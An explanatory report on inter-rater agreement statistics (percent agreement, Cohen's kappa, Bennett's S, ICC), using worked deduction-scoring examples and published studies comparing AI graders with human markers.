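# Measuring rater agreement with ICC(3,1) and Bennett's S, and when percent agreement misleads

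## Raters, point deductions and what agreement means

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters who judge the same work separately reach the same result. A rater may be a person or an AI model, and the item they rate may be an exam answer, a translation or another AI model's response. Medicine, psychology, education and linguistics all measure agreement, mostly to check what Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, calls interchangeability, which means that either rater could stand in for the other and it wouldn't matter which of them gave a particular mark.

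The same German exam can receive grades several points apart on an 18-point scale, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers. AI models now mark exams and translations too, and anyone who wants to rely on their marks has to show how closely they match human ones. Three figures can measure that match. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. Bennett's S adjusts that share for matches expected by chance, and the intraclass correlation ICC(3,1) compares the sizes of the point deductions.

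### Marking by deduction

In deduction scoring, the rater starts from full marks and takes points off for each fault. Marking software usually calls this negative scoring. Turnitin's *Scoring criteria and settings in a Handwritten Assignment* uses a 3-point question as an example. A correct answer keeps all 3 points, a partially correct one loses 1.5, and an incorrect one loses all 3, and the score cannot fall below zero. Gradescope, another marking platform, deducts by default, according to the University of Melbourne's *Marking in Gradescope*. In MQM, a scheme for scoring translations, the usual deductions are 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, according to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025). AI graders can also score by deduction. The one in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of handwritten university homework, follows a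 rubric of error codes, each with a maximum deduction.

Suppose a physics question worth 10 points asks how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres and how fast it is moving when it lands. The rubric lists four faults.

| Fault | Points off |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 4 |
| Steps missing | 3 |
| Arithmetic slip | 2 |
| Unit missing | 1 |

A student picks the right formulas and shows the steps, but makes an arithmetic error and gives the speed without a unit. Rater A deducts 2 points for the error and 1 for the missing unit, leaving 7. Rater B deducts 2 for the error but nothing for the unit, because it appears one line earlier, leaving 8. The raters disagree because the rubric doesn't specify whether a unit on the previous line counts, not because either was careless.

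Matching totals can also hide disagreement. The translation tariff deducts as much for one major error as for five minor ones, so two raters may both deduct 5 points without marking any of the same errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares an AI model's annotations with human ones separately by score, number of errors and location of the errors in the text.

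### A category and an amount

Each deduction gives two kinds of data, a category and an amount. The category can be whether the rater took off any points, or a level such as no fault, minor fault or major fault. For the falling stone, both raters took off points, so they agree on whether to deduct. They differ by one point on the amount, 3 points against 2.

Gwet makes this distinction the starting point of any analysis. Bennett's S and its better-known relative, Cohen's kappa, suit unordered categories, where two ratings either match or don't. The ICC suits amounts, because even excellent raters may rarely give exactly the same number, and how close their numbers are is more useful to know.

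Whole-number deductions can be treated as either categories or quantities. Gwet's rule is that numbers fixed before the rating starts count as categories, and a 10-point question allows only eleven whole-number deductions, from 0 to 10. Read strictly, that rule would exclude the ICC from most exam marking. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, are more permissive and accept statistics built for true quantities on rating scales, unless the assumption of equal steps is badly wrong. The permissive view seems better for point deductions, since the exam adds up the points as if each were worth the same.

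Keeping both kinds of data is useful because raters can disagree in one and not the other. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), teaching assistants and an AI grader marked 30 submissions of a five-part proof problem. The AI grader was built on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. When two human graders differed, often one of them had missed an error, whereas the AI grader often differed from a human because it judged the same error more harshly. Recording only "fault" or "no fault" would have captured the disagreements over missed errors but not much of the disagreement between the AI grader and humans.

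*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners all accepted one essay's final answer as correct but scored the essay 1, 7 and 8. They disagreed about the reasoning, which applied the relevant section of the law without giving its number. Three AI judges lowered the essay by one tier for the missing section number and scored it closer to 7 and 8 than to 1.

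### Percent agreement, exact and within one point

Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, calculates percent agreement by dividing the number of items that received the same rating from both raters by the number of items both rated. This measures exact agreement, whereas adjacent, or within-one, agreement also counts two scores as a match when they are one point apart.

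Here are the deductions of raters A and B on ten answers to the physics question. Answer 6 is the one described above.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Rater B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The raters give the same deduction on answers 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10, so exact agreement is 50%. Their deductions differ by more than one point only on answer 9, so within-one agreement is 90%. If the deductions are grouped as none, minor (1 to 3 points) or major (4 or more), the raters disagree on answers 3 and 8, and agreement is 80%. If the only question is whether each rater deducted anything, they disagree only on answer 3, and agreement is 90%.

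Merging two levels of a scale or widening the tolerance can turn a mismatch into a match, but not the reverse. Either step can therefore raise percent agreement but can't lower it, even though the raters' marks stay the same.

With real marks, too, the agreement rate depends on what counts as agreement. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, compared GPT-5.4's marks with human marks on 106 psychology assignments from Cambridge, where markers choose among 17 permitted marks between 0 and 100. The model's mark was identical to the human mark on 32.1% of the assignments, within three marks of it on 49.1%, and in the same degree class on 58.5%.

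Allowing a one-point difference raises agreement even more on short scales. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, had AI models score school maths answers, most of them on a scale from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the official human score exactly on 53.9% of answers and came within one point on 97.0%. But on a 0–4 scale, 13 of the 25 possible pairs of scores lie within one point of each other, compared with 31 of 121 on a 0–10 scale. Stemler writes that within-one agreement below 90% would be surprising on a scale of about four points, so the 97.0% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Testing programmes set lower targets for exact agreement on longer scales. Tian and colleagues cite 85% for two-point scales and 60% for six-point scales.

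### Agreement, consistency, reliability and validity

Raters show absolute agreement when they give the same numbers. They show consistency when they order and space the items alike, even if one is harsher throughout. If rater B always deducted 2 points more than rater A, their percent agreement would be zero even though they were perfectly consistent. This constant gap is called a severity offset, and anyone who knows its size can correct for it by giving B's students 2 points back.

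Tinsley and Weiss made up three small sets of ratings to separate agreement from consistency. In each set, three judges score ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. In the first, all the judges give identical scores, so agreement and consistency are both high. In the second, the judges' scores are spaced exactly 2 points apart, so no two judges give a counsellor the same score, but they rank all ten alike. In the third, nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, with a few 3s, and Tinsley and Weiss call the agreement high and the reliability low. Agreement is high in this set only if scores within one point of each other count as agreeing. The judges come that close on seven of the ten counsellors, but all three give the same score to only one, and Tinsley and Weiss themselves define agreement as giving exactly the same values.

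"Reliability" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Broadly, it means how well a measurement repeats when something incidental changes, such as the rater, the day or the run of a program. Tinsley and Weiss reserve it for what this report calls consistency. Gwet finds that usage "peculiar" and treats reliability and agreement between raters as the same thing. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients*, use the term for agreement, consistency or shared variance, and point out that different coefficients give different values on the same data. Some studies of AI grading also use "consistency" for how well a model repeats its own marks, so readers can rarely tell from the label alone what a study computed.

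Validity is the separate question of whether the marks measure what they are meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so it is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Similarly, if A and B both overlook the same wrong formula, they agree exactly, but the student keeps 4 points they should have lost under the rubric.

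Corsi and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash come from different companies, but their marks were very similar, and so were their errors. All three missed the human mark in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they also matched the human markers worst. These errors are measured against a single human mark, which may itself be wrong. Still, a second AI model's agreement with the first is poor evidence that either is right. For legal exams, *SoK* goes further and argues that a grading method must apply a stated standard and justify its result, not just match human graders.

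### Variance, chance and the scale from 0 to 1

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. To calculate it, we square each number's distance from the average, add up the squares, and divide by one less than the count of numbers. Deductions of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of zero. Deductions of 0, 2 and 4 have an average of 2 and squared distances of 4, 0 and 4, so their variance is 8 divided by 2, or 4.

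Marks vary because some answers are worse than others, because one rater may be harsher than another, and because of noise and raters' reactions to particular answers. The deductions for the ten physics answers run from 0 to 7, while the two raters' averages are 2.4 and 2.8, so most of the spread clearly comes from differences between the answers. The ICC is high when most of the spread comes from the items. That also explains the awkward set of ratings from Tinsley and Weiss. The ten counsellors all receive scores of about 4 or 5, so even small quirks of the judges make up a large part of the spread.

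Percent agreement doesn't account for matches that occur by chance, so 80% may be impressive or trivial. Gwet gives the example of triage nurses who sort patients into five levels of priority. Two nurses who are both unsure about a patient may still pick the same level by luck. A chance-corrected coefficient rescales agreement so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Stemler notes that a Cohen's kappa of zero doesn't mean the raters never agreed, and that a negative value means they agreed less often than chance predicts.

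A value of 0.6 is not the same finding for Bennett's S, Cohen's kappa and the ICC, because zero means something different on each scale. Bennett's S is zero when raters agree as often as they would by guessing evenly among the available categories. Cohen's kappa is zero when they agree as often as expected by chance, given how often each rater actually uses each category. The ICC does not involve guessing, and it is zero when differences between the items account for none of the spread in scores.

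### Three comparisons with an AI rater

When one of the raters is an AI model, there are three comparisons to make: human with human, AI with human, and AI with itself on repeated runs.

Agreement between human raters provides a baseline for judging an AI grader. Mahinpei and colleagues report that graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants chose the same rubric item for the quality of a solution 86.67% of the time. The AI grader matched the graduates 67.33% of the time and the undergraduates 62.67%. Without the human baseline, we couldn't tell whether 67% reflects a weak grader or a hard marking task. Both kinds of agreement are higher on simpler judgements. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters mark each criterion as a pass or a fail. The AI rater agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time.

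Repeated runs test whether the model would give the same mark tomorrow. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested this on a handwritten exam worth 20 marks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, graded 15 papers twice, a week apart, and the two sets of marks were nearly interchangeable. On 20 other papers, its totals differed from AlGhamdi's own by 0.85 marks on average and tended to be more generous. AlGhamdi argues that a grader needs both consistency and agreement with the human marker, because a model that matches the human on one run may not do so on the next, and a model that repeats its marks perfectly may be repeating its mistakes. Tinsley and Weiss raised the same concern about human raters, noting that three raters in complete disagreement can each be perfectly stable over time. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested gave almost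 the same marks over five repeated runs. GPT-5.4 was one of them, yet it gave the human mark on fewer than a third of the Cambridge assignments.

Neither study measured agreement between two human graders. AlGhamdi was the only human grader, so we don't know whether a second lecturer's marks would have differed from AlGhamdi's by less than 0.85. Corsi and colleagues had a single moderated mark for each assignment and took their benchmark from older research, in which the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

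## When percent agreement misleads

Raters A and B agreed on whether to deduct marks from nine of the ten physics answers. Whether 90% is good agreement depends on how common deductions are. When nearly every answer deserves full marks, two raters who rarely deduct any will agree on nearly every answer, even if neither can recognise a fault.

### How rare deductions inflate agreement

Suppose two raters don't read the answers at all. Each deducts on a random share p of them, independently of the other. Both deduct with probability p × p, and both leave an answer alone with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so their expected agreement is

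p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.5, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. At p = 0.05, it is 0.0025 + 0.9025, or 90.5%, almost all of it from answers where neither rater deducts. Both raters deduct on only one answer in 400.

| Share of answers on which each rater deducts | Expected agreement of raters who ignore the answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 5% | 90.5% |
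| 1% | 98.0% |

Very common faults have the same effect as rare ones. Two raters who each deduct on a random 95% of answers also agree on 90.5% of them by chance. With more than two categories, the expected agreement is the sum of the categories' squared shares.

In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of freelance work, human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work in place of a professional's. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which the paper presents as high reliability. But the agents succeeded on only 0.8% to 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree 95.1% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the success rates come from majority votes among three evaluators, and a single evaluator may accept work more often than the majority does. If each accepted 5%, chance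 agreement would be 90.5%, and the evaluators would have done somewhat better than chance. Either way, most of the 94.4% agreement comes from how rarely the agents' work was acceptable.

The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing one or calling them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, while picking at random among the three options would give about 33% agreement. Although 56.9% is lower than the previous agreement rate, it is therefore better evidence that the evaluators could tell good work from bad.

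### An AI that never deducts

If an AI grader gives full marks to 100 answers and a human deducts marks on 5 of them, the two agree on 95% of the answers, even though the AI missed every fault the human found. That is higher than the 90.5% agreement expected from two raters who each deduct marks at random on 5% of answers.

Such a grader can also score higher than one that finds most of the faults. Suppose a second AI finds 4 of the 5 faults but also deducts on 6 answers where the human did not. It disagrees with the human on 7 answers, for 93% agreement. Anyone who chose between the two graders by percent agreement would pick the useless one. A deduction raises expected agreement only if the human is more likely than not to deduct on the same answer, so when faults are rare and hard to spot, a grader can often gain agreement by not looking for them.

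*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on the behaviour of Cohen's kappa, notes that a skew like this can come from the items or from a rater who favours one category. Counting each rater's deductions can help separate these causes, which percent agreement can't do. Here the human made 5 deductions and the AI made none.

### Cohen's kappa on three samples

Jacob Cohen proposed his coefficient in 1960. It measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two raters achieve:

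kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one rater deducts on a share p of the items and the other on a share q, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). On the ten physics answers, A deducted on 7 and B on 8, so chance agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.74.

For the AI that never deducts, chance agreement with the human is 0.95, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is zero. For the AI that finds 4 of the 5 faults, chance agreement is 0.86 and kappa is 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.50, so kappa correctly ranks it above the AI that never deducts.

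The next table shows three samples of 100 answers. The two raters agree on 90 answers in each sample, but the number of answers where both made a deduction falls from 45 to 5 to 0.

| | Even split | Rare deductions | No shared deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both deduct | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the first rater deducts | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater deducts | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither deducts | 45 | 85 | 90 |
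| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Agreement on deductions | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agreement on non-deductions | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In the even split, each rater deducts on 50 answers, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the case with rare deductions, each rater deducts on 10 answers, so chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. In the case with no shared deduction, each rater deducts on 5 answers, so chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is −0.005 / 0.095 = −0.05.

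Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement is 10% in all three samples, but expected disagreement falls from 50% in the first to 18% in the second and 9.5% in the third. Ten disagreements are a fifth of the number expected by chance in the first sample, but slightly more than the number expected in the third. Bennett's S is 0.80 for all three because it fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two categories.

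### Agreement on deductions alone

The last two rows of the table split agreement by category. Agreement on deductions, or positive agreement, is the share of all deductions by either rater that the other rater matched:

positive agreement = 2 × both deduct / (2 × both deduct + only one + only the other)

In the case where deductions are rare, each rater deducts 10 times. For 10 of those 20 deductions, the other rater also deducted, so positive agreement is 0.50. Negative agreement applies the same formula to decisions to leave an answer alone. For 170 of those 180 decisions, the other rater also left the answer alone, so negative agreement is 0.94.

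Positive and negative agreement also have chance levels. If two raters each deduct at random on a share p of answers, their expected positive agreement is about p and their expected negative agreement is about 1 − p. The positive agreement of 0.50 is therefore well above its chance level of 0.10, but the negative agreement of 0.94 is only slightly above its chance level of 0.90. In the sample with no shared deduction, negative agreement is 0.95, no better than chance. When both raters deduct equally often, rescaling positive agreement by its chance level gives kappa exactly: (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.44.

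*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about statutes, publishes enough detail to calculate agreement separately for correct and incorrect answers. An AI judge and human raters both marked GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so overall agreement was 88.3%. The AI judge alone rejected 10.8%, and the humans alone rejected 0.9%. Agreement is 0.91 on correct answers and 0.82 on incorrect ones, and kappa is 0.74.

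The errors are almost all in one direction. Humans had accepted 28% of the answers that the AI judge rejected, but had rejected only about 1% of those it accepted. According to the study, this is because the judge is stricter with accurate but incomplete answers. For a grader that deducts points, this would mean that humans disagreed with more than a quarter of its deductions, which the 88.3% figure doesn't show.

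### The two paradoxes of kappa

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two situations in which kappa gives odd results. Both involve the marginals, the totals for how often each rater uses each category.

The first paradox is that agreement can be high while kappa is low, as in the samples with few deductions. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) calculated kappa for the same two tables with the categories swapped, so that nearly every item was a "yes", and also got 0.44 and −0.05.

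The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the raters differ more in how often they use each category. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables with 60% agreement, restated below in terms of deductions.

| | Similar deduction rates | Different deduction rates |
|---|---|---|
| Both deduct | 45 | 25 |
| Only the first rater deducts | 15 | 35 |
| Only the second rater deducts | 25 | 5 |
| Neither deducts | 15 | 35 |
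| Deductions by each rater | 60 and 70 | 60 and 30 |
| Chance agreement | 54% | 46% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The second rater's deductions fall from 70 to 30, far from the first rater's 60, yet kappa doubles. Rewriting the chance formula explains why:

chance agreement = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

If both raters deduct on more than half of the answers, or both on fewer than half, the product is positive and chance agreement is above 50%. If one rater is above half and the other below, chance agreement is below 50%, and the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa. The formula also explains the first paradox, since the product is largest when both rates are far from half on the same side.

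The second paradox is usually minor for rare faults. In the sample with rare deductions, suppose the first rater made all ten of the unmatched deductions. That rater would deduct on 15 answers and the other on 5, but kappa would rise only from 0.44 to 0.46. The practical danger is that a reader looking only at kappa could miss that one rater deducts three times as often as the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe two indices that other statisticians proposed reporting alongside kappa. The bias index is the difference between the raters' deduction rates, which is 0.10 in this example. The prevalence index is the difference between the share of items on which both raters deduct and the share on which neither does. Its absolute value is 0 for the even split and 0.80 for the sample with rare deductions.

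### Unfair to good raters, or right about the evidence?

In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet takes these paradoxes as evidence that kappa can be "unduly low" when raters agree almost perfectly. For example, if two raters each catch 95% of faulty answers, pass 95% of sound ones, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of answers however many are faulty. But their kappa is 0.81 if half of the answers are faulty, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. The raters are equally skilled in each case, so a reader who treats kappa as a measure of their skill will misjudge them.

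There is also an objection in principle to how kappa calculates chance agreement. It uses all the ratings, as if each could have been a guess. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* attributes to Gwet the argument that this is the wrong basis for the calculation. When two competent raters pass 85 sound answers, they mostly do so because the answers are sound, so it seems harsh to treat those matches as luck.

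The case for kappa uses the same two raters. When 5% of the answers are faulty, each rater deducts points on 9.5% of all answers, and half of those deductions are on sound answers. If one rater deducts points, the other does so only 50% of the time, compared with 90.5% when faults are common. That difference matters to a student who loses points. Kappa is lower because the deductions are less dependable on this exam, even though the raters haven't changed.

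A sample with few faults also provides little evidence about whether raters can find them. The raters with no shared deduction may be excellent, but their 100 ratings don't distinguish them from people who deduct at random. Even with five shared deductions, kappa would have dropped from 0.44 to 0.27 if one rater had missed two of them. Two such misses in the even split would have lowered it only from 0.80 to 0.76.

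When faults are rare, a low kappa means the ratings give little reason to believe the raters are good at finding faults, though it doesn't show that they are bad. Anyone deciding whether to use an AI grader usually needs to know this. Having more faulty answers in the sample would help more than switching to a different coefficient. *MKA* kept a balanced mix of passes and fails by removing redundant passing checks on high-scoring tasks. Its kappa of 0.91 and agreement of 96.2% imply that chance agreement was only about 58%, roughly what a pass rate of 70% would give. However, a kappa from a balanced sample may not hold on a real exam where faults are much rarer.

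Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised, because it was the most stable of the measures they compared. On the three samples above, AC1 is 0.80, 0.88 and 0.89, and B is 0.81, 0.88 and 0.90. Both rise as the shared deductions disappear. That may be acceptable where passing sound work matters as much as catching bad work, but it is a flaw in a test of fault-finding, where the agreement on deductions, which falls from 0.90 to 0.50 to 0, is far more informative.

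### Skewed ratings in published studies

Scores on scales with more than two points can also be skewed. In *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two psychology-trained graduate students and an AI model, Gemini-3, scored 522 counselling dialogues on four dimensions from 1 to 5. Under the rubric, 3 was the default and raters were to use 5 sparingly, but 79% to 82% of each rater's scores were 4s or 5s. The paper describes this as a possible ceiling effect, in which scores cluster at the top of the scale.

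Raters agree by chance more often when their ratings are concentrated on a few scores. Two raters who used all five scores equally often would agree on 20% of ratings by chance. If each rater gave 40% of their ratings a 4, 40% a 5, and spread the rest evenly over the other three scores, they would agree on 33% by chance, and on more if both favoured the same top score.

| | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
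|---|---|---|
| Human A and human B | 74.2% | 0.675 |
| Gemini-3 and human A | 78.7% | 0.770 |
| Gemini-3 and human B | 90.3% | 0.877 |

Yang and colleagues used a quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The three pairs of raters rank in the same order by kappa as by percent agreement. Percent agreement is fairly safe for comparisons like this one, where all three raters scored the same dialogues with a similar skew. It becomes unsafe when the samples differ, or when one rater uses the categories very differently from the rest, like the AI that never deducts points.

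The two human raters had their lowest weighted kappa, 0.546, on Perception, which covers how well the counsellor understands the client's emotions. Scores on that dimension were heavily concentrated at the top of the scale. The paper suggests that this leaves too little variation and makes kappa sensitive to small differences in rating style. But empathy may also be harder to judge than, for example, the practicality of advice, and a single coefficient isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The ICC has a similar problem when most deductions are zero.

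In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, percent agreement makes the gap between an AI judge and human reviewers look smaller than it is. Two humans and the judge decided whether answers met 200 rubric criteria. The humans agreed with each other on 94.5% of the criteria, and the judge agreed with one human on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%. Those figures are only 5 to 7.5 points lower, but the judge disagreed with the humans roughly twice as often as they disagreed with each other (10.5% and 13%, compared with 5.5%). The corresponding kappas are 0.82, 0.69 and 0.64. They imply that 64% to 69% agreement would be expected by chance, so only agreement above that level is informative about the judge.

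The most extreme published case here comes from *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which uses questions from Japan's national school assessment. Two people judged GPT-5's answers to open-ended maths questions and agreed on 70%, with a kappa of 0.00. The paper attributes the zero to prevalence, which is plausible. But kappa would also be zero if one rater accepted all of ten answers and the other accepted seven, because observed agreement and chance agreement would both be 70%. If something like that happened, the zero is fair, since a rater who accepts everything provides no information about which answers are wrong.

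### What GDPval's 66% and 71% mean

GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders compare a model's deliverable with a human professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that their automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, and that the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

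Neither figure is a plain percentage of matching verdicts. The paper scores a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, and defines agreement as the average of

1 − |H − A|

where H is the human grader's score and A the automated grader's. Identical verdicts earn 1, opposite preferences earn 0, and a tie set against a preference earns 0.5. An agreement of 66% could therefore come from 66 identical verdicts and 34 opposite ones, or from 32 identical verdicts and 68 in which one grader called a tie. Agreement between two experts uses the same formula. For the pass/fail verdicts in *MKA*, which borrowed the metric, half credit never arises and the result is ordinary percent agreement.

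Chance agreement depends on how often graders choose each verdict. If two independent graders both prefer the model with probability w, the human with probability l and neither with probability t, their expected agreement is

1 − 2wl − t(1 − t)

Chance agreement is 50% with an even split and no ties, and 5/9, or about 56%, if all three verdicts are equally likely. With a 50% baseline, the automated grader is 15.7 points above chance and the experts are 20.8 points above, so the grader's improvement over chance is about three quarters of the experts'. With a 56% baseline, it is about two thirds. Both fractions are well below the 93% found by dividing 65.7 by 70.8. These are bounds for two simple cases, and an exact correction would need the mix of verdicts for each model.

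The mix matters because some models almost always lose. Suppose graders prefer a weak model's work 10% of the time, call a tie 10% of the time and prefer the human's work otherwise. Chance agreement is then 75%, above both of the reported averages. A grader who always chose the human's work without opening the files would reach 85% agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both kinds of agreement were highest for the less capable models. They say this is because graders can more easily distinguish these models' work from a professional's and are less likely to prefer it. The first reason reflects a real ability to tell the work apart, but the second is partly the prevalence effect.

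The paper describes Cohen's kappa and similar statistics as less directly applicable because the paper's scores are ordered. That objection is fair for basic kappa, but weighted kappa handles ordered scores, as in *PsychAgent*. A weighted kappa with credits of 1, 0.5 and 0 would correct this same agreement measure for chance.

Stronger models have since changed the chance level. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* from OpenAI reports a share of wins and ties of 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and a later conference poster for *GDPval* reports roughly 74% for the top model. If none of those were ties, chance agreement would be about 53% for GPT-5, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for the top model. A grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time on the top model's work would then be only about 4 points above chance.

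## How Bennett's S is calculated and what it corrects

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein introduced the coefficient S in 1954, in a paper that compared interviews with limited-response questions, where people choose from a short list of answers. Two answers picked at random from such a list match less often as the list gets longer, half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

### From percent agreement to S

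If two raters each choose among q categories evenly at random, they both choose any particular category with probability 1/q × 1/q. They could match on any of the q categories, so their expected agreement is q × 1/q², or 1/q. Expected agreement is also 1/q if only one rater chooses this way, because that rater has a 1/q chance of matching whatever category the other chooses.

S has the same form as Cohen's kappa but sets chance agreement at 1/q. If P is percent agreement written as a proportion,

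S = (P − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q) = (qP − 1) / (q − 1)

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, gives an equivalent version that starts from disagreement:

S = 1 − q(1 − P) / (q − 1)

Each percentage point of disagreement lowers S by 0.02 with two categories, 0.015 with three, and only slightly more than 0.01 with many. If the raters never agree, S is −1/(q − 1), where q is the number of categories. This is −1 for two categories but only −0.1 for eleven.

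For the ten physics answers, S depends on how finely we record the deductions.

| What counts as a category | Categories | Percent agreement | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deduction, or none | 2 | 90% | 0.80 |
| None, minor or major | 3 | 80% | 0.70 |
| The exact deduction, 0 to 10 | 11 | 50% | 0.45 |

The correction is smallest in the last row because two people guessing among eleven deductions would rarely match.

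If raters guess evenly among the categories, S estimates the share of answers on which neither rater was guessing. Suppose both recognise the right category on 80% of answers, and at least one of them picks at random on the other 20%. With two categories, they agree on all of the 80% and half of the rest, so percent agreement is 90% and S is 0.80.

### The standard error of S

Percent agreement from a sample of N items has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/N). S stretches differences in P by a factor of q/(q − 1), so its standard error is

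q/(q − 1) × √(P(1 − P)/N)

For 90% agreement on 100 answers with two categories, S is 0.80 and its standard error is 2 × √(0.09/100), or 0.06. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 0.68 to 0.92. In an example from AgreeStat, the statistics company where Gwet works, two methods of diagnosis sort 223 patients into four categories and agree on 58.7% of them, which gives an S of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.04.

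The standard error formula is unreliable for very small samples. With the ten physics answers, the standard error is 0.19 and the interval extends to 1.17, although S can't exceed 1. If the raters agree on every answer, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even for a sample of five. It also assumes that the items are independent. With a hundred answers from 20 students, five each, the true standard error is probably larger than the formula gives, because one student's unclear handwriting can cause several disagreements.

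### One coefficient with many names

Other researchers have reinvented S several times. Warrens (2012), in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, lists Janson and Vegelius's C, Janes's RE and Brennan and Prediger's kappa-n as equivalents, along with Holley and Guilford's G for two categories. Randolph's "free-marginal kappa" extends the same idea to more than two raters. For two categories, S also equals PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 (*Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026). In this family of coefficients, chance agreement depends only on the number of categories, not on the raters or the items (*Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, 2024).

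S appears in AI research from 2025 and 2026 under the names PABAK and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. *Counting on Consensus* says that researchers rarely use S, which may be true of the name.

### Why S does not correct for prevalence

For a fixed number of categories, S is a linear rescaling of percent agreement (P), and with two categories it is 2P − 1. It therefore ranks graders in the same order as percent agreement, and rare faults inflate both. S is 0.80 for all three samples of 100 answers with 90% agreement, including the one where the raters shared no deductions. The AI that never deducts agrees with the human on 95% of answers and gets an S of 0.90, while the AI that finds four of the five faults gets 0.86.

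PABAK calculates kappa for an imaginary table, rather than correcting for prevalence as its name suggests. It replaces the two counts of matches with their average, and does the same for the two counts of mismatches. In the sample with rare deductions, both raters deducted on 5 answers and both passed 85. Averaging turns these into 45 and 45, the counts in the evenly split sample, where kappa is 0.80. The sample with no shared deduction has matches of 0 and 90, which also become 45 and 45. PABAK is thus what kappa would be if faults were common and the raters still agreed just as often, but we can't tell from a sample with few faults whether they would.

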